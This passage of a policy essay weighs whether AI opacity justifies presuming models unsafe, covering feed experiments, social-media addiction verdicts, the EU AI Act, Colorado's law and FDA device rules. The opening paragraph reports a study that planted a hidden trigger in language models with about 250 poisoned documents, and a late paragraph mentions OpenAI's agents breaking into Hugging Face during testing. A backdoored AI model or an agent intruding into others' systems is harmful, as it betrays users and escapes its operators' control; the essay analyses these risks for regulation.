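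These are good reasons to distrust promises of perfect security, but they are weaker evidence about actual models. They describe worst cases, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue only that a large model is very unlikely to be easier to secure than an average. A large error in the weights also need not change behaviour much. Spread evenly over a trillion parameters, a distance of 1,000 moves each one by only 0.001. But an attacker would try to push the weights in a direction that does change behaviour, and experiments suggest that a small amount of poisoned data can be enough. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute used about 250 poisoned documents to plant a hidden trigger in language models, and models with 13 billion parameters needed no more documents than models with 600 million.

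El-Mhamdi and colleagues want regulators to apply a "presumption of non-compliance" to large AI models. Regulators would presume that a model breaks data-protection or discrimination law, even without evidence, until an independent agency had certified it. They compare this to the rules for aircraft, medicines, food and cars. They also call for a moratorium on the large-scale deployment and sale of large models, and of any high-dimensional model trained mostly on varied, user-generated data.

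That wording covers recommendation systems, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues name those of YouTube, Facebook, Twitter and TikTok. They calculate that YouTube makes tens of millions of potentially life-endangering recommendations a day, even if only 1 per cent of its recommendations concern vaccination, climate change or mental health.

Their examples don't include spam filters, and their reasoning counts less against spam filters than against the models they discuss. People mostly agree about which messages are junk, so honest reports resemble one another, which makes planted ones easier to spot. A naive Bayes filter might learn 50,000 numbers from the mail of a billion people. The privacy formula's ratio of learned numbers to people is then 1 to 20,000, compared with 1,000 to 1 for the large model. A large neural spam filter has less of this advantage.

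Opacity plays almost no part in the impossibility results. A model that engineers could fully understand would still memorise private messages and learn from planted ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore reach a conclusion much like that of the argument from opacity without relying on premise 1.

Their criticism of testing does give premise 2 some support. Google reported in 2017 that 15 per cent of each day's searches were new, so nobody could have tested them in advance. One study they cite found that YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, while those for "climate manipulation" returned largely unscientific ones. An auditor who tried only "climate change" would have passed the system.

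### Experiments on feeds

Presuming recommenders unsafe would be less absurd if they were known to do harm. Researchers have tested whether they do by changing the feeds of randomly chosen users and comparing the results.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a feed that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms, according to *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms and less uncivil content on Facebook, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

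Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) point out in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that switching an algorithm off may not undo its effects. In the summer of 2023, they assigned 4,965 American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among the roughly one quarter who had previously chosen the chronological feed, those switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations towards conservative positions on an index of questions about policy and current events. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely than the comparison group to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, and neither change affected hostility between supporters of the two parties.

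The explanation seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. Gauthier and colleagues also found that the algorithm promoted conservative posts and demoted those of traditional news organisations. They learned this by studying the posts in people's feeds, without examining the model itself. The finding supports part of Wiedemann's complaint about X, at least for the 2023 version of the ranking system, which X has since rebuilt.

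Many conservatives would not call this shift a harm. But anyone might worry that a ranking system can change people's opinions, whether or not its owner intends it to, and that turning the system off doesn't change them back. If so, correcting the system after release may come too late for people who have already used it.

Other researchers have used browser extensions to re-rank feeds without the platforms' help. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules, which made up about a tenth of participants' feeds. During the last seven days, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. On a scale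 from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95 per cent confidence intervals that run from nearly zero to more than 4 degrees. Participants' anger and sadness changed while they scrolled, but the researchers found no effect on these emotions afterwards.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest and longest of these extension experiments, re-ranked Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 US election. It tested five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking, such as promoting compassionate posts or inserting reliable news. Taken together, the alternatives reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and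 the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees out of 100, roughly as much as it widens in the United States over two and a half years.

Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly worse experiences online. Three of the ten main outcomes changed by a statistically significant amount, compared with an average of 0.5 expected by chance alone. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and the researchers expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed. The experiment compared one ranking with another, so it shows that platforms could rank posts somewhat better but doesn't measure how much harm existing feeds do overall.

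An experiment with 600 people in each group can't detect an effect that changes the opinion of one user in 500, but on a platform with 100 million users that effect would change the opinions of 200,000 people. H may therefore be large for a recommender even if no single user is much worse off.

Withholding a recommender also does fairly little harm, because a platform can fall back on a chronological feed. That feed has risks of its own, though, and Meta's users saw more untrustworthy content on it. Adopting a rule that presumes the algorithm harmful and the chronological feed safe would mean ignoring the evidence of those risks.

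### Juries and addictive design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design or operation of their platforms (Huamani and Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026). The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman who said the platforms had harmed her as a child. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, plus punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (*Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, Law360, 2026). A day earlier, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking consumer protection laws (*Meta and YouTube found liable on all counts in landmark trial*, The Independent, 2026).

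The Los Angeles verdict is not final. The judge refused to overturn it in June (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and both companies appealed in July (NewsRadio WFLA, *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict*, 2026). In the autumn, Meta settled with a plaintiff during jury selection for a second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*). A federal case that went to trial in August involves far larger sums. *The Meta social media trial* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that California's lawyer put the amount at stake at $193 billion, while Meta put it at $1.4 trillion.

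These cases show that it isn't absurd to hold the makers of recommenders responsible for harm, but they have much less to do with opacity. According to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026), the lawyers in Los Angeles focused on features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, constant notifications and beauty filters. That approach helped them get around Section 230, the law that largely shields platforms from liability for what users post. Infinite scroll isn't opaque, since any engineer can read the code and see that the feed never ends.

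The plaintiff also bore the burden of proving that the companies' negligence had harmed her, and the jurors split 10 to 2 on questions about negligence, according to the Daily Journal. Critics think she met that burden too easily. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the verdicts depend on an idea of social media addiction that experts have repeatedly called wrong. If that dispute is hard to settle with the harmed person in court, a platform would find it at least as hard to prove in advance that its feed will harm nobody.

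### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act already places duties on platforms that use recommenders, before anyone sues. Since 2023 it has applied to very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. At least once a year, each must assess the serious risks its service creates, including risks to elections, public health, children and users' mental well-being. The assessment must consider the design of the recommender system. The platform must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on the results. It must also offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

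A platform must also assess these risks before it introduces a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. In 2024 TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings because TikTok had not assessed the risks beforehand, and TikTok withdrew the rewards programme from the EU.

This is a real burden on recommender systems, and hardly anyone thinks it shows European law to be absurd. But it is much lighter than presuming a system unsafe until it is shown to be safe, because the platform writes the assessment itself and doesn't need the Commission's approval before it launches a feature. The burden also depends on the platform's size rather than on opacity, so a large platform would have the same duties even if its recommender were fully readable, and a small one would escape them even if it used an unreadable neural network.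 An attempt to add large platforms' recommenders to the high-risk list in the EU's AI Act failed.

Spam filters in email fall outside these duties, because the Act does not treat private email as an online platform.

### Political email and the spam filter

A 2022 study by Hassan Iqbal and colleagues at North Carolina State University suggests that a spam filter might do more harm than losing an occasional message. They opened 102 email accounts with Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from candidates in the 2020 US elections. Over five months the accounts received more than 300,000 campaign emails. Gmail marked Republican candidates' emails as spam at a rate about 59 percentage points higher than Democrats'. Outlook and Yahoo marked Democrats' emails as spam at higher rates than Republicans', by about 20 and 14 points respectively.

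The accounts had no history, unlike most voters' accounts. When the researchers moved campaign emails from the spam folder to the inbox, as an interested user might, Gmail's gap shrank sharply. The study also can't establish what caused the gap. Campaigns may have sent mail in different ways, and a filter that learns from complaints will send more mail to spam from senders who annoy more people. Iqbal and colleagues did not measure whether the filtering changed votes or donations. In 2023 the Federal Election Commission dismissed a Republican complaint against Google based on the study.

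The researchers found the gap without reading the filter, though reading it might have helped to explain the gap. A readable filter could be just as biased, since a table of words might give high spam scores to phrases that one party's fundraisers favour.

Keeping every spam filter off the market until its maker had ruled out such effects would do more harm than good, since close to half of all email is spam. A lighter burden might be worthwhile. In the earlier invented example, a spam filter did up to $500,000 of expected harm, too little to justify withholding it. Suppose a yearly test on mail from different senders costs $50,000 and lets the maker remove a fifth of the harm. If the harm is at the top of the range, the test saves $100,000, twice its cost. It could therefore be reasonable to expect some evidence from a spam filter's maker.

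### Duties that opacity already triggers

Some laws do respond to opacity, though in different ways. The table includes a proposal by Rudin for comparison.

| Rule | Duty | What opacity prevents |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | Give a refused applicant the specific reasons | Using a model whose refusals the lender can't explain |
| French ruling of 2018 | Explain in detail how an algorithm treated a person | Basing an official decision solely on an algorithm that rewrites its own rules unchecked |
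| EU Product Liability Directive | Answer a presumption in court after somebody suffers damage | Nothing before release |
| Rudin's proposal | Choose a readable model if it performs as well | Using an opaque model where a readable one matches it |

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected credit applicants to a statement of the specific reasons, such as too little income or too many missed payments. Under the regulation that implements the act, the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stated that the complexity of a lender's model was no excuse. Because that statement was only guidance, a later administration can withdraw it, but the duty to give reasons is in the act itself, so only Congress can repeal it.

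A lender can comply without understanding every weight in its model. For example, it might calculate which changes to the application would have raised the score enough for approval. The result is useful to the applicant, but the method falls well short of inspecting the model.

France's Constitutional Council went further in June 2018, when it ruled on a law that let public authorities base decisions about individuals on an algorithm alone. It upheld the law on condition that the responsible official understands the algorithm, and any changes to it, well enough to explain clearly and in detail to the person concerned how it was applied. The Council concluded that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the official's control and approval.

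Of these laws, this ruling comes closest to the argument from opacity, since it forbids a use of a system because nobody could explain the result. A neural network whose weights stay fixed after training doesn't revise its own rules, but the official would still have to explain the network's decisions in detail, which may be impossible. However, the ban covers only official decisions that no person makes. An authority may use the same network to help a person decide, and a company may sell it to anybody else.

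The EU's new Product Liability Directive addresses opacity after damage has occurred. It treats software as a product and applies to products companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The need for it is clear from *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022), a study by European Commission researchers and others that predates the directive. Someone injured by a defective product normally has to prove the defect and show that it caused the damage. Using examples such as delivery drones and cleaning robots, Fernández Llorca and colleagues argue that opacity can make this very hard, even for an expert with access to the developer's documents, training data and logs. They recommend easing the victim's burden of proof.

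Article 10 of the directive requires a court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions hold. First, proving the point must be excessively difficult for the victim, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, even after the company has disclosed its evidence. The directive's preamble gives the example of a victim who would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Second, the victim must show that the defect or link is likely. The company can then try to rebut the presumption.

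Suppose a delivery drone swerves into a pedestrian in clear weather and nobody can tell from its neural network why. Under the directive, the pedestrian no longer loses a claim merely because the network is unreadable. But opacity alone isn't enough, because the claim also requires an injury and some evidence of a defect. The directive will seldom matter for a spam filter, because it covers injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, and sending a message to the junk folder causes none of these.

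### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2019) gives a more direct reason to object to opacity. Developers often defend a black box by supplying a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin points out that this explanation can't be completely faithful, because if it matched the black box in every case, the black box would be unnecessary. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, it is wrong about the other 10 per cent, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

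Rudin also denies that opaque models are generally more accurate when the data consist of meaningful items such as age and criminal record. The main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending and that may draw on more than 130 pieces of information. Rudin and colleagues found a readable rule that was about as accurate on data from Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who is:

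- male and aged 18 to 20;
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences; or
- of any age with more than three previous offences.

A defendant can check this rule and notice if a clerk entered the wrong number of offences. Such an error is much harder to find in a secret score built from more than 130 items. The rule isn't necessarily fair, but anyone who objects to its use of sex can see how the rule uses it.

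Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should use a black box when an equally good readable model exists. A milder version would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Under either rule, opacity itself counts against a model, because when two systems do the same job equally well, opacity has drawbacks and no compensating benefit.

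Rudin's test is awkward for anyone who wants to restrict frontier models. COMPAS would fail it, but a frontier model would pass because it has no readable equivalent. Gmail's filter would probably pass too, if a table of words lets through more spam. By itself, a rule against avoidable opacity is harder on small models that predict from tables of data than on the largest models.

### How much of the argument survives

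Accepting that ordinary machine learning should also carry a burden answers part of the objection. It isn't absurd to require a large social network to assess its risks, a lender to explain its decisions or a mail provider to run occasional tests. A critic who calls any burden on these systems ridiculous overlooks the burdens that some of them already bear.

But the original argument requires much more. If it applies equally to all opaque systems, neural spam filters and most large feeds must stay off the market until their makers show that they are safe. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would accept something close to this for recommenders, but their reasons are privacy and poisoning, not opacity.

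The advocate can instead let the burden vary, with a simple test for the spam filter, an annual assessment for the feed and a ban on release for the frontier model. This position is much easier to accept. But all three systems may be opaque, so their burdens would differ because of the harm each could do, not because of opacity.

Opacity can still justify a weaker burden than a presumption that the system is unsafe. When nobody can understand how a system works, the company that built it usually still has test results, logs and the means to run more experiments, while the people it affects have almost none of these. This imbalance is a good reason to require the company to explain its decisions where it can, document its tests and disclose evidence after an accident. The same reasoning applies to spam filters and frontier models, without absurd results. However, a frontier developer could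 accept all of these duties and still release its model immediately.

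## Setting the default by hazard category

A hazard category is a class of uses or products, such as hiring or medical devices, that a law treats as dangerous enough for extra duties. Lawmakers can put heavier duties on hiring software than on spam filters by listing hiring as a dangerous use and leaving out mail sorting, regardless of which software is harder to inspect. The European Union's AI Act relies mainly on such categories, which its drafters chose after considering rules that would have covered every AI system, including spam filters.

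### Why the EU did not regulate all AI alike

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act and published a study of the alternatives, the *Impact Assessment* (2021). The study traces the problems with AI to five features: opacity, complexity, continuous adaptation, autonomous behaviour and dependence on data. It counts opacity as a problem because opaque systems make breaches of the law hard to detect and prove. The Commission's *AI Act* page, an overview of the finished law, gives a similar reason for having rules. People often can't find out why an AI system made a decision, so a rejected job applicant may be unable to tell whether the rejection was unfair.

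Neither reason implies that an opaque system is probably dangerous, and the Commission never proposed to presume so.

The assessment compared five policies, from a voluntary label to compulsory rules for all AI. Three of them bear on the spam filter:

- Option 3 put duties only on a list of high-risk uses. Providers, the companies that put systems on the market, would have to meet standards for data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
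- Option 3+ added voluntary codes of conduct for everything else.
- Option 4 put the full duties of Option 3 on every AI system, whatever its risk.

Option 4 is close to what critics say the argument from opacity leads to. The Commission estimated its cost by assuming that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop and that compliance would add 4 to 5 per cent. It applied this to a high forecast of €65 billion for AI investment in the EU in 2025:

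0.04 to 0.05 × €65 billion = €2.6 billion to €3.25 billion

The Commission rounded this to about €3 billion. If high-risk uses made up 5 to 15 per cent of all applications, Option 3 would cost €150 million to €450 million, a range the Commission widened to €100 million to €500 million. These are upper limits on the cost of meeting the requirements and exclude the cost of proving compliance to an outside body.

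The share of 5 to 15 per cent was an assumption. Legislators had not yet settled the list, and the Commission reasoned that high-risk uses would be exceptional. A list covering half of all applications would have cost €1.5 billion.

The Commission called Option 4 disproportionate because it would impose burdens whether or not a system's risks justified them, at a much higher cost and with "no or only small additional benefits". Yet in the same assessment, the Commission expected greater safety gains from Option 4, because companies would have to test every system before selling it, and thought it might also protect fundamental rights better. It cautioned, however, that heavy duties could stop companies from developing low-risk tools that themselves protect people, such as software that detects bias.

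Covering all AI would have cost about €2.5 billion to €2.9 billion more than covering only the high-risk uses. By the reasoning of the pH rule, the extra cost is justified only if it prevents at least that much harm from systems outside the list. The Commission judged that it would not, which is plausible for most small systems.

The figures are a much weaker reason to exempt the largest spam filters. Most of the cost of Option 4 comes from the number of systems it covers. At €170,000 each, €65 billion would pay for about 380,000 average systems. Even at a hundred times the Commission's estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 per system, compliance would cost the maker of a filter with a billion users less than a tenth of a cent per user. Exempting small systems would also have cut the total.

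None of the five options put a light compulsory duty on all AI. The comparison therefore counts against giving a spam filter the same duties as a hiring tool, but not against requiring a modest yearly test from the filter's maker.

### Four systems under the Act

The Act as adopted in 2024 follows the approach of Option 3+. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out four questions that a provider has to answer to tell whether a system is high-risk.

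1. Is it an AI system? It must infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or recommendations, so software that only follows hand-written rules doesn't count.
2. Is it a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU law already requires an outside body to check? Many medical devices are in this group.
3. Does the provider intend it for a use listed in Annex III, an appendix to the Act? The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and elections.
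4. If the use is on the list, does an exemption apply?

A system is high-risk if the answer to question 2 is yes, or if its use is on the list and no exemption applies. The Act also bans a few practices, such as social scoring.

A trained spam filter is an AI system because it infers from examples how to sort mail. But it isn't part of a regulated product, and sorting mail isn't a listed use, so its maker doesn't have the duties for high-risk systems. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, puts email spam filters and personalised product suggestions among the vast majority of AI applications, which present no particular risk.

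Annex III lists systems for recruiting people, including those that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft guidelines clarify which AI systems are high-risk under EU AI Act* (2026), a recruitment system can be high-risk even if it only supports a human recruiter.

The exemptions cover systems that have little influence on a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for a human assessment. Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that the exemptions are narrow under the draft guidelines. Software that finds duplicate applications could qualify, but a tool that scores applicants could not, because the exemptions never apply to systems that profile people.

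Opacity doesn't affect any of these steps. A hiring tool that scored applications with a short, readable table of words would be high-risk, while Gmail's Transformer is not, although hardly anyone could explain how it classifies a message.

For a platform's recommender, the nearest item on the list is AI intended to influence an election or the way people vote. European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* reports that the draft guidelines exclude general recommenders that show political posts among other content, while accepting that such systems can influence political opinions. Coverage depends on whether the provider means to influence voters.

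This leaves out side effects, so a shift in users' political views, like the one in the 2023 experiment on X, wouldn't make a feed high-risk unless the company intended the feed to affect how people vote. The same kind of software is high-risk if a company uses it to target job advertisements, because Annex III lists that use under employment.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to classify as high-risk the systems that recommend users' posts on very large social media platforms, as the Digital Services Act defines them. The final AI Act left these systems out after negotiations with the member states. The Digital Services Act already required the same platforms to assess their recommenders, which weakened the case for a second set of duties. But only the high-risk rules would have required platforms to show that a feed met a standard before launching it.

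Even regulators have trouble classifying recommenders. The German guide that treats product suggestions as posing no particular risk also lists "recommendation algorithms" under limited risk, which carries transparency duties. But the Act's main article on transparency covers chatbots, deepfakes and emotion recognition, and doesn't mention recommenders.

A chatbot built on a general-purpose frontier model can rank job applicants, write poems or explain a tax form. Under the draft guidelines, its classification depends on how the provider presents it. If the provider describes it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, it counts as intended for those uses too. The provider can keep it out of the high-risk category by excluding all the listed uses, clearly and everywhere. Forbidding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show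 a manager ranking CVs.

### What being high-risk requires, and when

The Act puts the burden of proof on the provider of a high-risk system, who must show that the system meets the requirements before selling it. But for most listed uses, the provider does this check itself. The European Commission accepted in 2021 that checks by an independent body would protect fundamental rights more effectively, but reserved them for a few cases, such as AI in products that already need an outside check.

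The Act requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it properly, and an opaque system can meet this requirement. A hiring tool might do so by providing a score, a list of the qualifications that raised or lowered it, and a report of the tool's error rates for different groups, even if nobody can predict its scores from its weights.

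None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that received the member states' final approval in June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| High-risk systems | Duties begin |
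|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems appeared only in October 2026. Without standards, a provider knows that its system must be accurate and robust but has little guidance on how accurate is enough. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendment only bought time and that the demands on high-risk systems are still excessive.

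### Colorado's list of exceptions

Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), a system was high-risk if it took a "consequential decision" itself or weighed heavily in one. Such decisions significantly affect whether someone can get schooling, a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or essential public services. The act excluded several technologies by name, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers, video games and "spam- and robocall-filtering".

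A listed technology lost the exclusion and counted as high-risk if, once in use, it made or substantially shaped a consequential decision. If an employer ran every job application through a spam filter and rejected whatever landed in the junk folder, the filter would probably be high-risk, because its output would help decide who got an interview and could change the result. Under the EU's rules, the filter's maker would have no high-risk duties because it intended the filter for sorting mail, but an employer that turned it into a hiring tool could acquire duties of its own.

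Colorado's list also excluded chatbots that answer questions and make recommendations, provided that a usage policy forbade discriminatory or harmful content. A chatbot running on a frontier model could therefore be in the same exempt group as a spam filter. This made sense for an act about discrimination, since a chatbot that helps someone plan a holiday doesn't deny anyone a job or a loan. But the right grouping depends on which harm a legislature has in mind, and one worried about biological weapons would have separated the two.

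The act did not presume even high-risk systems to be dangerous. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and they had to give customers information about a system's data, testing and limits. If the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a developer who had met these requirements had taken reasonable care.

The act never took effect. Colorado postponed it, then replaced it in May 2026 with a law that drops the high-risk category but still exempts everyday technologies.

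### Uses that nobody has listed

Cabral objects that lists of uses lag behind technology. The AI Act's history supports this. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and Parliament and the member states had to add one during the negotiations.

The Commission can add uses to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, without a new law, and must consider every year whether to do so. Its first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), published in May, proposed no change to the list. About a fifth of the 547 respondents to a consultation had suggested additions, but many member states thought it was too early to amend the list because the duties attached to it had not yet started.

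In the review, one member state asked about chatbots that offer emotional support as a kind of self-help therapy. A chatbot sold as a treatment for depression is probably a medical device, and one that manipulates its users in a seriously harmful way may be illegal. Most of the others fit none of the listed uses, even though a bad conversation could hurt a vulnerable person. The Commission decided to monitor them.

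To add a use to the list, the Commission must find that it belongs to one of the eight areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. The report describes this as a demonstrable risk, for which novelty or public concern is not enough. Providers of listed uses have the burden of proof, but so does anyone who wants to add a use. A new use is therefore exempt until somebody produces evidence against it. For a use that nobody understands yet, this is nearly the opposite of presuming it unsafe until it is shown to be safe.

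Defenders of lists can reply that a list lets companies know in advance what the law requires. The Commission considered having each provider judge its own system against general criteria and chose a list instead, partly for this reason. Legislators can also act quickly when a gap is obvious. The same review found that the Act's bans didn't cover AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. The amendment approved in June added such a ban, which took effect in December 2026. However, that harm was already widespread and easy to recognise, and legislators are much slower to update a list for a danger that nobody has seen yet.

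### A strict default with a quick way out

American law on medical devices starts from the opposite presumption. It puts devices in three classes, from simple items such as bandages in class I to pacemakers in class III, which has the strictest rules. Since 1976, a new device with no close equivalent on the market has gone automatically into class III, however harmless it looks. Its maker must normally win full approval before selling it, usually with evidence from clinical trials.

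Since 1997, a maker has been able to ask the FDA to move its device to a lower class, on the ground that lighter controls are enough to make it reasonably safe and effective. This is called De Novo classification. By law the agency has 120 days to decide, but it often takes longer. If it agrees, makers of similar devices can get the same classification by showing that theirs are substantially equivalent.

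IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, took this route in 2018. It had no equivalent because it was the first authorised device to give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the image. The FDA considered a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten clinics, in which the program correctly identified 87.4 per cent of those with more than mild disease and 89.5 per cent of those without it. Although IDx-DR relies on neural networks, the agency put it in class II rather than the strictest class on the basis of these results. The program does one narrow job, and doctors can check its answers against an expert's reading of the same eyes.

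This rule combines two conditions that the argument from opacity treats as one. The device category limits the rule to products that can injure patients, so it never applies to a hospital's spam filter. Novelty then identifies the products that people know least about. It is a better sign of this than opacity, because a familiar product can have a long safety record even if nobody understands how it works, as aspirin did.

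A quick exit also reduces D, the loss from withholding a product while its maker gathers evidence. If the same rule applied to all AI, the maker of the first trained spam filter could have left the strict class after a few thousand test messages, and later filters could have followed as equivalents. The difficulty would be the number of cases, since the FDA grants only a few dozen De Novo requests a year, while developers produce thousands of new AI applications.

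An easy exit also carries a risk, because small changes can add up to a product very different from the one regulators first examined. The FDA cleared one metal-on-metal artificial hip as substantially equivalent to earlier implants, without a clinical trial. Its maker recalled it in 2010 after unusually many patients needed a second operation. The developer of a new frontier model could similarly call it equivalent to the previous one, but a modest gain in general ability might make a dangerous task possible for the first time.

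### Whether the categories follow the risks

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Martin Ebers, a professor of law at the University of Tartu, argues that the EU drew up its categories without enough evidence of risk and without weighing risks against benefits. Broad categories also group dissimilar systems together. For example, a hiring tool used by a shop that takes on two people a year is in the same category as one that screens millions of applicants.

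The Commission's review gives some idea of how thin the evidence is. It examined 3,791 incidents collected between January 2024 and May 2025 in a database run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Almost half were outside the Act's scope or already came under other EU laws. About 30 per cent deserved a closer look, and a third of those, or roughly 380 incidents, probably belonged to the eight high-risk areas. Many of these involved uses already on the list, such as scanning CVs and flagging housing benefit recipients as possible fraudsters.

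This suggests that the list isn't arbitrary, but it doesn't show that the listed uses are riskier than others. The database draws mainly on news reports, which miss harms that nobody notices. It also doesn't record how many systems are in use. If 100 incidents came from 1,000 hiring tools and another 100 from a million shopping recommenders, the raw counts would be identical, but there would be one incident for every 10 hiring tools and one for every 10,000 recommenders.

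One reply to Ebers is that legislators can't wait for good statistics. Turner and Hartzell's threshold problem applies, since a rule that requires strong evidence is least useful when evidence is scarce. Legislators also had a reason to worry about hiring and lending software that they didn't have for spam filters. They had decades of experience with people discriminating in hiring and lending, so they had reason to expect the same from software trained on past decisions.

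This reply justifies a provisional list better than a permanent one. The Commission may remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, if removing it doesn't reduce people's overall protection. The Commission also acknowledged in 2021 that risk rises continuously from zero to extremely high. Any list has to draw a line somewhere on that scale, so systems just on either side of it will have very different duties despite posing almost the same risk.

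### Models with no fixed use

A category based on intended use works well for a product with one job. A general-purpose model has no single job, so its category under the Act depends on what its provider promises or what a customer does with it. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, explains that customers who choose how to use a tool such as ChatGPT define its intended purpose and may take on a provider's duties. Suppose a small company uses a chatbot to rank job applicants, although the chatbot's provider has clearly forbidden this. The company may have to document the system and show that it is accurate and robust, without access to the model's training data or weights. The developer, which has both, could have no duties under the high-risk rules.

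The Act's high-risk category also fits the worst dangers poorly, because it depends on a system's intended purpose, and no developer markets a model for making biological weapons or breaking into other people's computers. The Act defines foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose, so even likely misuse can't make a model high-risk, though a provider must consider it once the system is high-risk for some other reason. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models do depend on what a model can do.

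Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, thinks legislators should regulate high-risk applications, in areas such as health care and criminal justice, and leave the development of models alone. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, which people can use for good or ill. Nobody can guarantee that a computer will never help a criminal, and a developer who had to guarantee this of a model could comply only by keeping it from the public. Howard argues that a few companies and governments would then control a very powerful technology, and that outside researchers who might find its flaws or build defences against it would lose access.

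Under this argument, a spam filter or a frontier model would have to pass a test if somebody used it to decide who gets a job, but not merely because it is opaque. The argument therefore treats the two alike without an absurd result. Howard's point about impossible guarantees also applies to the strict reading of the argument from opacity, which sets a burden of proof that no developer could meet.

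But the comparison with pens and computers holds only if the law can identify and deter the users who cause harm. A terrorist won't file the documents that a hospital would file when buying diagnostic software. Making weapons is already a crime, so adding it to a list of high-risk uses would change little. If the damage is irreversible, punishing the culprit afterwards doesn't help the victims. Howard can answer that wide access also helps defenders, for example by letting more people find and fix security flaws. That is a good answer where defenders can act quickly, as they often can with software, but it is less convincing for a pathogen, because producing and distributing a vaccine takes months.

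Regulating uses also assumes that a model does no damage until somebody puts it to use. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company was testing them, not using them for hiring, lending or diagnosis. A legislature could add the testing of hacking abilities to its list of dangerous uses, but to cover this incident it would have had to foresee the risk beforehand.

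## Setting the default by capability threshold

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give substantial help in making a biological weapon, at which stricter duties begin. It depends on what a model can do, regardless of its intended use, so a threshold for hacking ability could have covered the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Such a rule would impose stricter duties on a model that can help a terrorist, even if researchers could interpret every part of it, but not on a completely opaque spam filter.

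Abilities are hard to measure, so lawmakers have mostly used the amount of computation that goes into training a model as a stand-in. A compute threshold is the amount, counted in FLOP, above which a law treats a model as potentially dangerous. One FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

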